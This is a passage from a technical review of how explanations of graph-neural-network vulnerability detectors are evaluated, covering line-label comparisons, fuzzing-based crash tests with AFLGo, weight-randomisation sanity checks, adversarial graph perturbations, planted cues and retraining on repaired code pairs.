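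Counting only deleted and modified lines, as Chu and colleagues did for CFExplainer, avoids the extra labels on neighbouring lines. But when a repair only adds code, there are no labelled lines to compare with the explanation. For a missing check, the most useful answer would be the place between two lines where the check belongs. The dependence rule labels nearby statements instead, and a developer who sees one of them still has to work out what is missing.

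In some functions, whether a line is faulty depends on code elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues show a SARD function that copies 100 bytes into a buffer it receives from its caller. SARD labels the same text vulnerable in one program and safe in another, depending on the buffer's size. Big-Vul has a similar conflict when a second patch changes a function that an earlier patch had repaired, because the version between the two patches counts as both repaired and vulnerable. Cheng and colleagues treated all such cases as vulnerable. A detector given only the SARD function can't distinguish the vulnerable program from the safe one, so an explanation that marks the line that copies the bytes may match the label even though the detector had no information about the buffer's size.

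### When a match is the wrong test

Even perfect line labels would not show what a detector used. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) objects to judging explainers by known answers because the network may rely on other evidence. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises this objection as a set of pitfalls, all of which can occur with code.

A network may learn to recognise only one class and treat the other as the default. *DT+GNN* (2022), which builds graph networks out of decision trees so that people can follow their reasoning, gives an example. The network had to distinguish graphs with a house shape from graphs with a cycle. It learned what a house is and classified everything else as a cycle, so no part of a cycle was evidence for its verdict. A vulnerability detector could work the same way:

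$$f = 1 - x_c$$

Here $x_c$ is 1 if the function checks the length of its input and 0 otherwise. `duplicate` has no check, so its score of 1 comes entirely from the constant. Line 3 is labelled, but an explainer that highlighted it would misdescribe the detector.

A detector may also use only part of the labelled evidence. If it flags `store` because of the call on line 4 and ignores line 5, a faithful explanation covers half of the triggering lines. Highlighting both calls would raise the coverage but make the explanation less faithful.

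A trivial method may also match the known answers without using the network, as choosing the function header does in Big-Vul. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that even random nodes or edges can recover the known answers in some existing benchmarks. Finally, the network may perform badly, and a mismatch is then only weak evidence of a fault in the explainer. This applies to Big-Vul, where all the detectors that Cheng and colleagues tested did much worse than on SARD.

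Faber and colleagues recommend artificial datasets that avoid these problems, and built three. Tortorella (2025) instead presents 15 benchmarks based on real molecules. The known answers are small structures that occur mainly in one class, and Weisfeiler–Leman refinement selects them. This procedure repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels, much as message passing does, so a graph network can learn any structure that the procedure can distinguish, although a particular network may not have done so.

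An explainer with low coverage of triggering lines may be right to leave them out, since the same lines can appear in repaired programs. Low coverage of fixing lines is harder to justify this way, but the detector may be at fault rather than the explainer. Cheng and colleagues investigate this possibility by retraining detectors and repairing programs by hand.

Cheng and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that an explanation made up of features unrelated to the vulnerability has no value to its users. An analyst has to find the bug, whichever features the detector used. This justifies coverage as a measure of practical use, but coverage evaluates the detector and the explainer together. A low score is therefore a good reason not to give the highlighted lines to a developer, but it is weak evidence that the explainer is unfaithful.

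If only the location of the bug matters, explainers should also be compared with other tools that locate bugs, such as LineVD and conventional code analysis tools like Infer, whether or not those tools reveal anything about the detector.

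## Comparison with crashes found by running the program

Labels taken from patches can be wrong or missing, but anyone with the program and the right input can reproduce a crash. Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023) therefore compare highlighted lines with the places where programs crash. They find the crashes by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically generated inputs until one makes it fail.

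### Directed fuzzing

A fuzzer such as AFL starts from a few sample inputs, called seeds. It changes a seed at random, runs the program on the changed input, and keeps that input as a new seed if the program took a new path through the code. AFL adds small checks to the program during compilation to record which code runs.

An ordinary fuzzer spreads its effort over the whole program, while a directed fuzzer tries to reach target lines that the user chooses. Böhme, Pham and colleagues, in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing*, introduced a directed version of AFL called AFLGo. During compilation, AFLGo calculates the distance $d(b)$ from every block of code $b$ to the targets, using the control flow within functions and the calls between them. The distance of a seed $s$ is the mean over the set $B(s)$ of blocks that it runs:

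$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|B(s)|}\sum_{b \in B(s)} d(b)$$

AFLGo begins by exploring broadly, because the closest seed may lead to a dead end. It then gradually generates more of its new inputs from seeds with a small distance. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that AFLGo reproduces known crashes more efficiently than AFL.

Böhme and colleagues demonstrate AFLGo on Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let outsiders read private data from memory. The change that introduced it added just over 500 lines to a library of almost half a million. AFLGo exposed the flaw in 19 minutes on average when given the changed lines as targets. Katch, which finds inputs by solving the conditions along a path, didn't expose it in 24 hours.

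### Three measures of an explanation

Ganz, Rall and colleagues use AFLGo to test an explainer in four steps:

1. Explain the detector's prediction, convert the result to line scores and take the ten highest-scoring lines of each vulnerable function.
2. Run AFLGo for an hour with these lines as targets.
3. Run each crashing input again in a debugger, with a breakpoint on every highlighted line, so that the program pauses whenever it reaches one.
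4. Calculate three measures from the crashes and the pauses.

The first measure is the number of distinct crashes and hangs divided by the number of distinct paths the fuzzer found. The division is meant to correct for the fact that random targets send the fuzzer through more of the program, where it finds more unrelated crashes. The second measure is the share of highlighted lines that the program reaches on the way to a crash. The third is the average distance from those lines to the crash.

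An overflow doesn't always crash a program, so the researchers compile each program with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program at an invalid memory access.

The function `store` shows how the second measure works. If `first` is too long, the program stops on line 4 and never reaches line 5. If only `last` is too long, the program runs lines 3 and 4 and stops on line 5. If the fuzzer finds both crashes, an explanation that highlights lines 3 and 4 has a hit rate of 100%, although line 3 is a harmless condition that runs before both crashes and causes neither. An explanation that highlights the two overflows, on lines 4 and 5, has an average hit rate of only 75%.

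### A flaw in libxml2

Ganz, Rall and colleagues illustrate the problem with CVE-2016-1834, a flaw in the XML library libxml2. The code joins two strings by counting the characters of the first, reserving memory for both and copying the second into place. If the first string is long enough, the count overflows and becomes negative. The program then reserves too little memory, and the copy runs past the end of the reserved space. The fix stops the function if the count is negative.

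| Line | What the line does | Highlighted by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | adds one to the count | SmoothGrad |
| 8 | returns the count | SmoothGrad |
| 23 | stores the count as `size` | GradCAM |
| 26 | reserves the memory | GNNExplainer |
| 31 | copies the second string and crashes | none of the three |
| 32 | writes the final zero byte | GradCAM |

All three explainers were applied to ReVeal. SmoothGrad does best in a deletion test, because deleting lines 6 and 8 stops ReVeal from flagging the code, but deleting line 26 does not. Ganz, Rall and colleagues argue that GNNExplainer would instead do best in a comparison with a crash found by a fuzzer, because line 26 runs just before the crash, whereas line 32 comes after it and can't be reached.

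The example supports GNNExplainer less clearly than the researchers suggest. The counter overflows on line 6, so SmoothGrad marked the origin of the fault, while GNNExplainer marked a line close to its effect. The researchers call line 8 a false positive, but lines 6 and 8 both run before the crash, so SmoothGrad gets the same perfect hit rate as GNNExplainer. Only the distance measure could distinguish the two methods. The comparison is also hypothetical, since the researchers reason about what the fuzzer would find, and this flaw isn't among the seven for which they report fuzzing times.

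### The experiment

The main experiment applied GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SmoothGrad and GradCAM to two detectors, Devign (about 70% accurate on its test data) and ReVeal (about 78%). The programs were libxml2 (65 vulnerable versions), the Flash library Libming (69) and the image library Giflib (8). None of their code was in the detectors' training data. Each experiment ran five times.

For comparison, the researchers fuzzed with no targets, with random target lines from functions known to contain bugs, and with target lines from two static analysers, Flawfinder and CPPCheck, which search code for suspicious patterns. They also tested LineVul and VulDeeLocator, two detectors that read code as tokens and produce their own line-level explanations.

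They summarised crashes per path by fitting the curve $a \log t + b$ to the percentage after $t$ seconds and comparing the slopes $a$. The slopes in the table are averages of their results over the three programs and, for the four graph explainers, over both detectors.

| Source of target lines | Slope of crashes per path | Lines hit | Distance to crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 1.07 | 15.5% | 0.084 s |
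| SmoothGrad | 1.05 | 11.1% | 0.077 s |
| LineVul | 1.04 | 10.0% | 0.084 s |
| GradCAM | 1.03 | 9.3% | 0.097 s |
| VulDeeLocator | 1.02 | 10.5% | 0.094 s |
| PGExplainer | 0.98 | 10.0% | 0.088 s |
| No targets (AFL) | 0.94 | – | – |
| Random lines | 0.84 | 8.2% | 0.124 s |
| CPPCheck | 0.81 | – | – |
| Flawfinder | 0.71 | – | – |

The clearest result is GNNExplainer's hit rate, which is nearly twice that of random lines, with standard deviations of at most 0.4 percentage points. Even so, about 85% of the lines GNNExplainer highlighted played no part in the crashes.

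The distances are harder to interpret. Ganz, Rall and colleagues define them as a number of executed statements but report them in seconds. A processor can execute millions of instructions in 0.077 seconds, so the figure is a poor guide to how many lines a developer would have to read. It may also include debugger overhead. The average covers only lines that the program reached, so an explainer can score well with a few close lines among many irrelevant ones.

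The explainers differ little in crashes per path. Most of their lead over random lines comes from Giflib, where their slopes average 0.72, compared with 0.30 for random lines. But AFL without any targets reached 0.71 there. On Libming, the four explainers' slopes range from 2.00 to 2.16, compared with 1.98 for random lines. On libxml2, GNNExplainer had the highest slope with Devign, 0.48, but its slope with ReVeal was 0.21, below the 0.25 for random lines.

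In his thesis, Ganz reports values between 1.96 and 2.15 for the four explainers on this measure, about twice LineVul's 1.04. These values match the slopes in the paper only if one adds the averages for the two detectors, and even then three of the values are listed beside the wrong explainer. Averaging over the detectors instead of adding removes the apparent advantage over LineVul.

The static analysers do worse on average than randomly chosen lines, but those lines came from functions already known to contain bugs. The explainers probably had the same advantage, since the researchers describe selecting ten lines "per vulnerable function". A static analyser that has to search a whole program has a harder task. Ganz gives no hit rates or distances for the two static analysers because they found too few defects.

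Explanations did speed up the search for known flaws. With SmoothGrad's lines from Devign as targets, the fuzzer reproduced six crashes about two to five times as fast as AFL without targets. It found a seventh in three and a half hours, while AFL failed to find it in 24 hours. The comparison did not test random lines as targets, so the gain may come from knowing the right function rather than the right lines within it.

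### Why the ranking differs from the deletion study

In 2021, Ganz and colleagues found that general-purpose explainers did better than graph-specific ones in deletion tests. In their 2023 paper, they concluded that graph-specific explainers highlight vulnerabilities best and that deletion tests can mislead.

One reason for the difference is that the two tests measure different things. Ganz, Rall and colleagues give the example of an image network that tells boats from cars by detecting water. Deleting the water ruins the network's accuracy, so an explanation that highlights the water does well in a deletion test, although the water isn't part of the boat. They see this as a flaw in deletion tests, but the explanation is faithful to the network.

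The two studies also tested different sets of explainers. Much of the general-purpose methods' lead in 2021 came from CAM and integrated gradients, which the 2023 study left out. Of the four explainers in both studies, the graph-specific GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were already ahead of SmoothGrad and GradCAM on ReVeal in 2021, though none of the four beat random choice. SmoothGrad and GradCAM clearly beat both graph-specific methods only on the Java detector BGNN4VD, which the 2023 study didn't include. The practical advice barely changed, since the 2021 study had already recommended GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating vulnerabilities.

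The 2023 paper also includes a deletion test of the same four explainers on the same three programs, which allows a fairer comparison. Removing the ten highest-scoring lines affected ReVeal most when GradCAM or SmoothGrad had chosen them, whereas GNNExplainer had the best hit rate and distance on ReVeal. The deletion test showed almost no differences between the explainers on Devign, so the evidence for a real reversal in their ranking comes only from ReVeal.

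It is also odd that deletion favoured GradCAM and SmoothGrad on ReVeal in 2023 but not in 2021. The 2023 study used different training data, deleted lines instead of nodes, and divided each node's score by the number of lines the node spans. Any of these differences could have changed the ranking.

The results support GNNExplainer more than graph-specific explainers as a group. PGExplainer scores worse than SmoothGrad on all three measures in the table. Ganz, Rall and colleagues point out that a graph-specific explainer had the best slope in four of the six combinations of program and detector, but on Libming with Devign, GNNExplainer led by only 2.15 to 2.14.

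### Problems with crashes as a test

If a detector relies on an irrelevant feature, such as the variable name `rc`, an explanation that faithfully shows this will usually score poorly when compared with crashes. In `duplicate`, it would score well by accident, because the declaration of `rc` runs shortly before the overflow. The problem may be common, since Pintore and colleagues argue that accidental correlations in the data are often the main influence on how machine-learning models perform.

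The method also misses flaws that don't crash the program. Ganz, Rall and colleagues list command injection and missing authorisation among the weaknesses that learned detectors can find but fuzzers can't. Even when a flaw does cause a crash, the fuzzer may take too long to reach it. With a limit of one hour, it would usually have missed the crash that took three and a half hours to reproduce. An explainer gets no credit for correctly marking a flaw that the fuzzer missed.

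Each explainer is also tested against a different set of crashes, because the lines it selects determine where the fuzzer searches. A high hit rate may partly mean that those lines were easy to reach. Random lines have the same advantage, so comparing explainers with them is still useful, but testing all explanations against one fixed set of crashes would be fairer.

The method also does not check that a crash comes from the flaw the detector was supposed to find. Ganz, Rall and colleagues expect unrelated crashes to be rare and argue that any defect near a suspected vulnerability deserves attention. That is reasonable for a security audit, but an unrelated crash is poor evidence that an explainer located the original flaw.

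Even when a crash comes from the right flaw, the crash site can be a poor reference point. *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that crashes inside a helper function when one of the function's eight callers passes a length of −1. The repair adds a check before that call. An explanation that marked the call would be more useful than one that marked the crashing line, but it would have a greater crash distance.

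A single mistake can also cause crashes in several places. In Libming, a missing bounds check can crash the program on any of six lines in two functions. AFLGo took a median of 1,418 seconds to find the flaw when only the crash line in the original report counted, and 159 seconds when all six lines did. The distance from a highlighted line to the crash likewise depends on which of the six the program reaches first.

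Kim and colleagues ran each fuzzing experiment 160 times for up to 24 hours and found that earlier studies often used too few repetitions. Five one-hour runs are few by that standard, particularly given the small differences in crashes per path. The choice of fuzzer also matters. Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBAFLGO* that many directed fuzzers build on AFLGo or similarly old software and lack improvements that modern fuzzers rely on. A faster fuzzer might find crashes that AFLGo missed near highlighted lines.

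### Later tests with crashes and human reviewers

*SoK* (2024), by Weissberg, Imgrund and colleagues including Ganz, compares methods for choosing a fuzzer's targets on a fixed set of crashes. The set contains more than 1,600 reproducible crashes from 97 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each method scores pieces of code, and the researchers measure how well the scores pick out the code that crashed. No fuzzer runs during the comparison, so a fuzzer's speed and luck can't affect the ranking.

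Simple software metrics, such as the vulnerability scores from the Leopard tool, did best for every type of crash. Language models for code, such as CodeT5+, came close. Both beat common rules of thumb, such as targeting recently changed code. The study ranks ways of choosing targets and doesn't test explanations of graph detectors, but its results suggest a baseline that the 2023 experiment lacked. If lines from the most complex functions produced as many crashes as GNNExplainer's lines, the explainer would add little for someone who only wants to find bugs.

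Castiglione, Maugeri and Bella (2025), in *Machine Learning for Vulnerability Detection as Target Oracle*, use crashes to check the detector instead of the explainer. When a detector flags a library function as suspicious, their system generates a small program that calls the function with fuzzed inputs. A crash could then confirm that the function is faulty, but it would not show that the detector relied on the faulty line. They demonstrate the method on one known flaw in the image library LIBGD and plan a larger test.

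Human reviewers could judge flaws that never cause a crash, and they could recognise a useful line far from the crash site. In 2021, Ganz and colleagues called a study with experts intractable, and Ganz's thesis calls manual assessment too costly. The people who rated Coca's explanations were also shown the correct statements. A more informative study would give developers functions whose flaws they don't know, show the explainer's highlighted lines to only some of the developers, and measure how long each group takes to find the flaw. Showing a third group randomly highlighted lines would reveal whether any benefit came from the explainer's choice of lines.

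## Tests that change the detector or the code

Labels and crashes can show where a flaw is, but not which lines a detector used. To test whether an explainer identifies those lines, researchers can change the detector, its training data or the code, predict the effect on a faithful explanation, and check whether the explainer's output matches. For example, the explanation should change if they replace the detector's weights with random numbers.

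### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes this test for image networks and illustrates it with a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The gradient explanation of this model is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes whenever the weights do. For a deep network, the test randomises the weights all at once, one layer after another, or in a single layer, and compares each new explanation with the original.

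An explainer that ranked the nodes of `store` by their number of neighbours would fail because it ignores the detector. It would put the `if` first whether the detector was trained or had random weights. Real explainers may do something similar. In the deletion tests on ReVeal, seven explainers got nearly identical results, possibly because they all picked nodes near the top of the syntax tree. If they picked the same nodes in a ReVeal with random weights, the preference would come from the shape of the tree, not from anything ReVeal had learned.

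*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the test to a graph network that forecasts the weather. It randomises all the weights with five seeds and correlates the trained network's integrated-gradients scores with those of each randomised network. It also correlates the randomised networks' scores with one another, to show how much similarity comes from the input and the network's structure alone. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the randomised networks' scores were always more similar to one another than to the trained network's, so training had affected the explanations. The results were much the same for 50 random predictions and for 50 with especially large errors, and gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients.

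The comparison between random networks also addresses an objection from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). An explainer can do well in the original test because its scores are noisy and so differ after any change to the weights. An explainer that returned fresh random numbers would pass that test perfectly. It would fail the *GNN-VIEW* version, because its scores would differ as much between two random networks as between a trained and a random one.

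A second objection in *Shortcomings* is that randomising the upper layers leaves some of the network's activation statistics almost unchanged, so a low-noise explanation can legitimately keep some of its original pattern. The same could happen in a graph detector, where messages travel along the same edges whatever the weights are.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the data. It uses images that contain several objects and trains one network to predict a digit and another to predict a shape, so a faithful explanation should highlight a different object for each network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass this version of the test. For code, researchers could train one copy of ReVeal to detect overflows and another to detect memory leaks, then explain both copies on functions that contain both flaws. This would be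 more informative than comparing a trained detector with one that has random weights, because both copies would perform a meaningful task and the researchers would know roughly which lines each should use.

### Small changes to trained weights

If a small change to a detector's weights hardly affects its behaviour, the explanation should hardly change either. In 2023, researchers tested this kind of stability on code with six explainers (GNN-LRP, DeepLIFT, GradCAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX) and four detectors (DeepWuKong, Devign, IVDetect and ReVeal). The explainers performed poorly on stability, on effectiveness, and on robustness, meaning consistent explanations for similar vulnerabilities.

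No group of explainers was best throughout. Perturbation-based methods, which alter the input and observe the effect, were more stable under changes to the detector's parameters. A group that the researchers call "instance-independent" did better on effectiveness and robustness. The researchers attribute the perturbation-based methods' stability to their being model-agnostic, but this stability is not necessarily a strength, because an explainer whose output didn't depend on the detector at all would be perfectly stable.

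A small change in the weights can also change a faithful ranking. Suppose a detector scores `store` as

$$f = 0.51\,x_4 + 0.49\,x_5.$$

Line 4 ranks first. If further training swaps the two weights, the score is still 1, but line 5 ranks first. A test that compared only the top line would record a complete change, although each line's contribution moved by only 0.02. Comparing the lines' contributions would show how small the change was.

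*Measuring What Matters* (2026) evaluates eight explainers on graphs other than code, and stability has little to do with quality in its results. Six gradient and decomposition methods had a perfect stability score of 1.00 for node features in a node classification task, but their scores for how pertinent the highlighted features were ranged from 0.58 to 0.94.

### Edits that preserve a program's behaviour

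Renaming a variable or swapping two independent statements doesn't affect whether a function is vulnerable. *LLMxCPG* (2025) uses such edits to check whether a detector has learned patterns of vulnerability or superficial features. Its detector, which uses code property graphs to select the code that a language model reads, flagged more functions from PrimeVul as vulnerable after they were edited, with higher recall and lower precision.

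Some types of edit affect a model's performance far more than others. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tests models that decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, including some that use graphs. Reordering code changed the F1 score by less than one point in 27 of 29 evaluations, and by 2.1 points at most. Replacing code with equivalent code and adding redundant code always had a larger effect. On one dataset, adding redundant code lowered CodeBERT's score by 74 points, replacing code lowered it by 29, and reordering code lowered it by 0.1, even though reordering affected 90% of the programs. A vulnerability detector that withstands reordering could therefore be sensitive to other harmless edits.

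Bian and colleagues confirmed that code models tend to give longer functions higher vulnerability scores. In 133 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, they inserted unrelated comments into the vulnerable version where the repair would go. Before the edit, the four models gave the vulnerable version the higher score in only 12% to 28% of pairs. When the comments added twice as many tokens as the repair, the share rose to between 59% and 91%. Comments can't make code more dangerous, so the rise came from how the models score code.

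Cheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in DeepWuKong, which replaces variable names with symbols such as VAR1 and VAR2. A preprocessing fault gave the same variable different numbers in a vulnerable program and its repaired version. DeepWuKong classified both versions correctly, but misclassified both when they changed the numbering by hand. This is a single example, but it shows that replacing names with neutral symbols doesn't necessarily stop a detector from using them.

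These experiments test detectors, but they also create cases in which part of the correct explanation is known. If inserting a comment raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, the comment caused the rise, and a faithful explanation of the new score must attribute part of it to the comment. An explanation that doesn't is wrong about the model, even if its highlighted lines match the flaw. For a graph detector, the test would need to insert harmless statements instead, because syntax trees normally omit comments.

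### Small changes to the graph

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, looked for the changes that affect an explanation most. Let $E$ be the edges of the original graph, $E_S$ the highlighted edges, $\tilde E$ the edges after the change and $\tilde E_S$ the edges highlighted then. Leaving out a condition that keeps the overall structure of the two graphs similar, an attacker solves

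$$\max_{\tilde E}\; |E_S \setminus \tilde E_S| \quad \text{such that} \quad E_S \subseteq \tilde E,\quad |E \,\triangle\, \tilde E| \le \xi,\quad f(\tilde G) = y.$$

The first condition stops the attacker from deleting the highlighted edges. The second limits the number of added and deleted edges to $\xi$, and the third requires the network's prediction to stay correct. An exact solution would take too long to compute, so the researchers use two approximations. The attacker needs to know the explainer's loss function and which edges it highlighted, but not its internal parameters.

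Changing only two edges could replace 70% of the edges the explainer highlighted. The same changes replaced half of the edges highlighted by an explainer of a different type. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) finds that small changes which preserve the prediction can produce very different explanations, and notes that earlier stability tests had used only random changes or changes that altered the prediction. Random changes can make an explainer look more stable than it is. In the edge-deletion tests on code graphs, for instance, integrated gradients kept almost all of its top nodes after heavy random deletion, but those tests don't show what a few well-chosen edits would do.

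None of these attacks used code, and an attacker would have less freedom with code. Removing the control-dependence edge from the `if` in `store` to line 5 means moving the call out of the `if`, which changes what the program does. Adding a data-flow edge requires a new use of a variable, and usually a new node. An attacker could still add statements that have no effect, but the 70% figure may not hold for code.

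Part of the change may also come from the explainer itself, since GNNExplainer's results differ between runs even when nothing has changed. In *GNNX-BENCH*, PGExplainer and another method, RCExplainer, were consistently more stable when the benchmark added noise to the graphs. The paper attributes RCExplainer's stability to the way it selects edges, which are meant to withstand changes elsewhere in the graph.

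*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) presents a method that divides a graph into parts and takes a vote on both the prediction and the explanation. Up to a certain number of changed edges, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same and the explanation to stay similar. However, the guarantee covers the voting classifier, not an existing detector. Splitting a code graph could also separate `malloc` from `strcpy`, leaving no part that contains the whole flaw. Because the vote depends on the order of the nodes, adding a harmless line that renumbers them could change the result.

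### Fragile explainers and fragile detectors

A detector can make the same prediction for a different reason after the code changes. Suppose `duplicate` contains the declaration `int rc = 0;`, and a detector outputs 1 if it finds either a variable called `rc` or both `malloc` and `strcpy`. Renaming `rc` leaves the output at 1, but the name no longer contributes to it. A faithful explanation would then drop the declaration, and the explainer would score worse on a stability test as a result. The attacks by Li, Pang and colleagues have the same ambiguity, because they require the prediction to stay the same but not the reasons for it.

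For plain gradients, *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) proves that the network's instability limits how unstable the explanation can be. The limit is higher for networks with larger weights. So if a small edit drastically changes a gradient explanation, the network must respond erratically near that input. The explanation may describe the gradient accurately but still be a poor guide to what produced the verdict.

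Other explainers need a direct check. A researcher could run the explainer several times on the unedited function to measure its own variation, then delete the old and the new highlighted lines from both versions of the code. Suppose the explanation moves from line 3 to line 5 after a renaming. If deleting line 3 from the renamed code still lowers the detector's score by 0.6 and deleting line 5 has no effect, the explainer is at fault. If deleting line 3 no longer matters, the explanation moved because the detector now relies on different code. The deletions have to be realistic, since a damaged graph can produce either result by accident.

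Robust training, such as the method that Cao and colleagues use in Coca, addresses the part of the problem caused by the detector, and choosing a better explainer addresses the rest. Pintore and colleagues suggest using comparisons of explainers to choose one before measuring how well a detector's evidence matches the flaw, so that a poor match is more likely to be due to the detector.

### Planted cues

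Researchers can also train a detector to rely on a feature they chose. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) puts every bird in its training images in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, which confirms that it had learned the backgrounds. The paper then compares each explanation with the area the background covers.

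Confirming the reliance separately is essential. Without the test on empty backgrounds, an explanation that highlighted the bird might be correct.

*GRAFT* (2026) plants a cue in graph data. It gives every node a new feature $z$ that is linked to one class, $c_0$:

$$P(z = 1 \mid y = c_0) = 1 - \sigma, \qquad P(z = 1 \mid y \neq c_0) = \sigma.$$

GRAFT ranks features for a whole class instead of explaining individual predictions. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the planted feature is present in 95% of nodes of the chosen class and 5% of the others. After retraining, GRAFT ranked this feature among the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine.

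A more demanding test varies the strength of the cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of ten percentage points, and trains a separate classifier at each step. An explainer should assign less importance to the real content of the images as the classifiers rely more on the block. The scores from the paper's own explainer followed this reliance closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.

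None of these experiments used code, but the same design would easily work on it. Researchers could insert `int rc = 0;` into 95% of the vulnerable training functions and 5% of the safe ones. With equal numbers of each, a detector that looked only for this line would be right 95% of the time. It would do far better than the detectors Chu and colleagues trained on Big-Vul, so training would strongly favour the cue. Adding the line to new functions and then removing it would show whether the detector used it. If it did, a faithful explainer should rank the line near the top, and researchers would know exactly where the line was.

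A planted pattern can also test whether an explainer identifies evidence that depends on edges. Groß and colleagues built their set of molecules with an added ring for this purpose. Each of its nine classes combines one of three chemical elements with one of three arrangements on the ring. The element appears only in the node features and the arrangement only in the edges, so a network that ignored either could distinguish only three groups. In a similar set of functions, the label could depend on both the presence of `strcpy` and the data-flow edge leading to it.

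In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, the network perfectly classified artificial graphs with planted patterns, and the paper concludes that any differences between the explainers came from the explainers themselves. The perfect score rules out classification errors as a cause, but even a perfect classifier may use only part of a pattern.

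*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses a planted cue to validate its own faithfulness tests. It trains an image model on a false link between objects and their surroundings, then checks whether those tests favour the explainers that highlight the surroundings. The same check would be useful for deletion tests on code, where nobody otherwise knows which explainer should score best.

An explainer that passes a planted-cue test may still miss an unexpected cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often expose false cues that people already suspect, but seem less reliable at exposing ones that nobody anticipated. People may also fail to act on what an explanation shows. In the user study in *Debugging Tests*, participants did not convincingly reject the model that had learned the backgrounds. A developer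 who sees the declaration of `rc` highlighted might take it for part of the flaw. Line-level explanations also can't show cues that don't belong to any particular line, such as the length of a function.

### Retraining on vulnerable and repaired pairs

Cheng and colleagues retrained detectors on data in which the fixing lines were almost the only difference between the classes. Each vulnerable function from SARD came with its repaired version, and they kept only pairs with the same number of lines, which generally have similar graphs. A detector trained on these pairs should rely more on the fixing lines, and a faithful explainer should highlight more of them.

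They left out detectors that work on slices, because slicing and renaming can introduce other differences. Devign became less accurate after retraining, so they dropped it too. That left ReVeal, IVDetect and TokenLSTM, which reads code as tokens. The tests covered poor input validation and memory access outside a buffer, the two kinds of flaw for which enough functions remained and accuracy stayed similar.

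The table shows the share of fixing lines covered and the Fidelity+ score with seven highlighted nodes, before and after retraining.

| Explainer | ReVeal, fixing lines | ReVeal, Fidelity+ | IVDetect, fixing lines | IVDetect, Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 73% → 80% | 0.74 → 0.51 | 70% → 58% | 0.93 → 0.89 |
| GNN-LRP | 73% → 80% | 0.53 → 0.28 | 90% → 93% | 0.86 → 0.84 |
| GradCAM | 40% → 68% | 0.45 → 0.21 | 85% → 89% | 0.62 → 0.69 |
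| PGExplainer | 65% → 50% | 0.42 → 0.11 | 72% → 79% | 0.50 → 0.44 |
| GNNExplainer | 57% → 56% | 0.31 → 0.14 | 69% → 68% | 0.57 → 0.60 |

GradCAM, DeepLIFT and GNN-LRP covered more of the fixing lines on ReVeal after retraining, but the two mask-learning methods did not. Cheng and colleagues conclude that explainers other than perturbation-based ones can capture, to some extent, what a detector relies on.

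The results on IVDetect don't fit this conclusion well. PGExplainer, which learns masks, gained seven percentage points, more than GradCAM or GNN-LRP, and DeepLIFT lost twelve. On TokenLSTM, SHAP gained the most, from 21% to 34% of the tokens on fixing lines, and LIME rose from 18% to 23%. SHAP and LIME both alter the input and observe the output. Cheng and colleagues don't class them as perturbation-based because both methods fit a simpler model to the results, but these gains suggest that altering the input isn't the problem in itself.

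It is also uncertain whether retraining changed ReVeal as intended. Cheng and colleagues checked by blanking all the triggering lines or all the fixing lines and measuring the fall in the score:

| Detector | Triggering lines blanked | Fixing lines blanked |
|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | 0.094 → 0.040 | 0.179 → 0.154 |
| IVDetect | 0.030 → 0.001 | 0.214 → 0.297 |
| TokenLSTM | 0.140 → 0.114 | 0.527 → 0.590 |

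IVDetect and TokenLSTM came to depend more on the fixing lines. ReVeal came to depend slightly less on them, although their effect rose from 1.9 to 3.9 times that of the triggering lines. Cheng and colleagues cite the fact that three explainers highlighted more fixing lines as evidence that ReVeal did shift towards them. That reasoning is circular if the aim is to test whether those explainers can be trusted. The evidence that the detector changed as intended is stronger for IVDetect, where DeepLIFT's explanations moved in the wrong direction.

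### Repairs the detectors had not seen

In a further experiment, Cheng and colleagues repaired SARD programs in new ways. They chose 100 correctly flagged samples for each of six types of flaw and fixed them by hand, using only tokens already in the dataset. For the program that copies 99 bytes out of a 50-byte buffer, they reduced the destination to 50 bytes in one version and copied only 50 bytes in another, instead of enlarging the source buffer.

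The detectors correctly classified few of the new repairs as safe: 32% for IVDetect, 20% for Devign, 19% for ReVeal and 10% for DeepWuKong. The three token-based detectors scored between 11% and 19%. Accuracy on the original repairs was 55 to 87 percentage points higher.

Some of the manual repairs may have been faulty. In the first version of the example, as printed, the destination shrinks to 50 bytes but line 10 still writes a zero byte at position 99, outside the buffer, so a detector would be right to flag it. The second version is sound, and such mistakes would have to be very common to explain accuracies as low as 10%.

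Most likely, the detectors had learned what SARD's standard repairs look like. Both manual repairs leave lines 3 to 5, which contain the number 50, unchanged. A detector that associates this text with the vulnerable class will still flag the repaired program, and a faithful explanation of the false alarm would highlight lines 3 to 5. These are also the labelled fixing lines of the original program, so an explanation can cover every fixing line even if the detector has never compared the sizes of the two buffers.

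### Do these results rule out fidelity?

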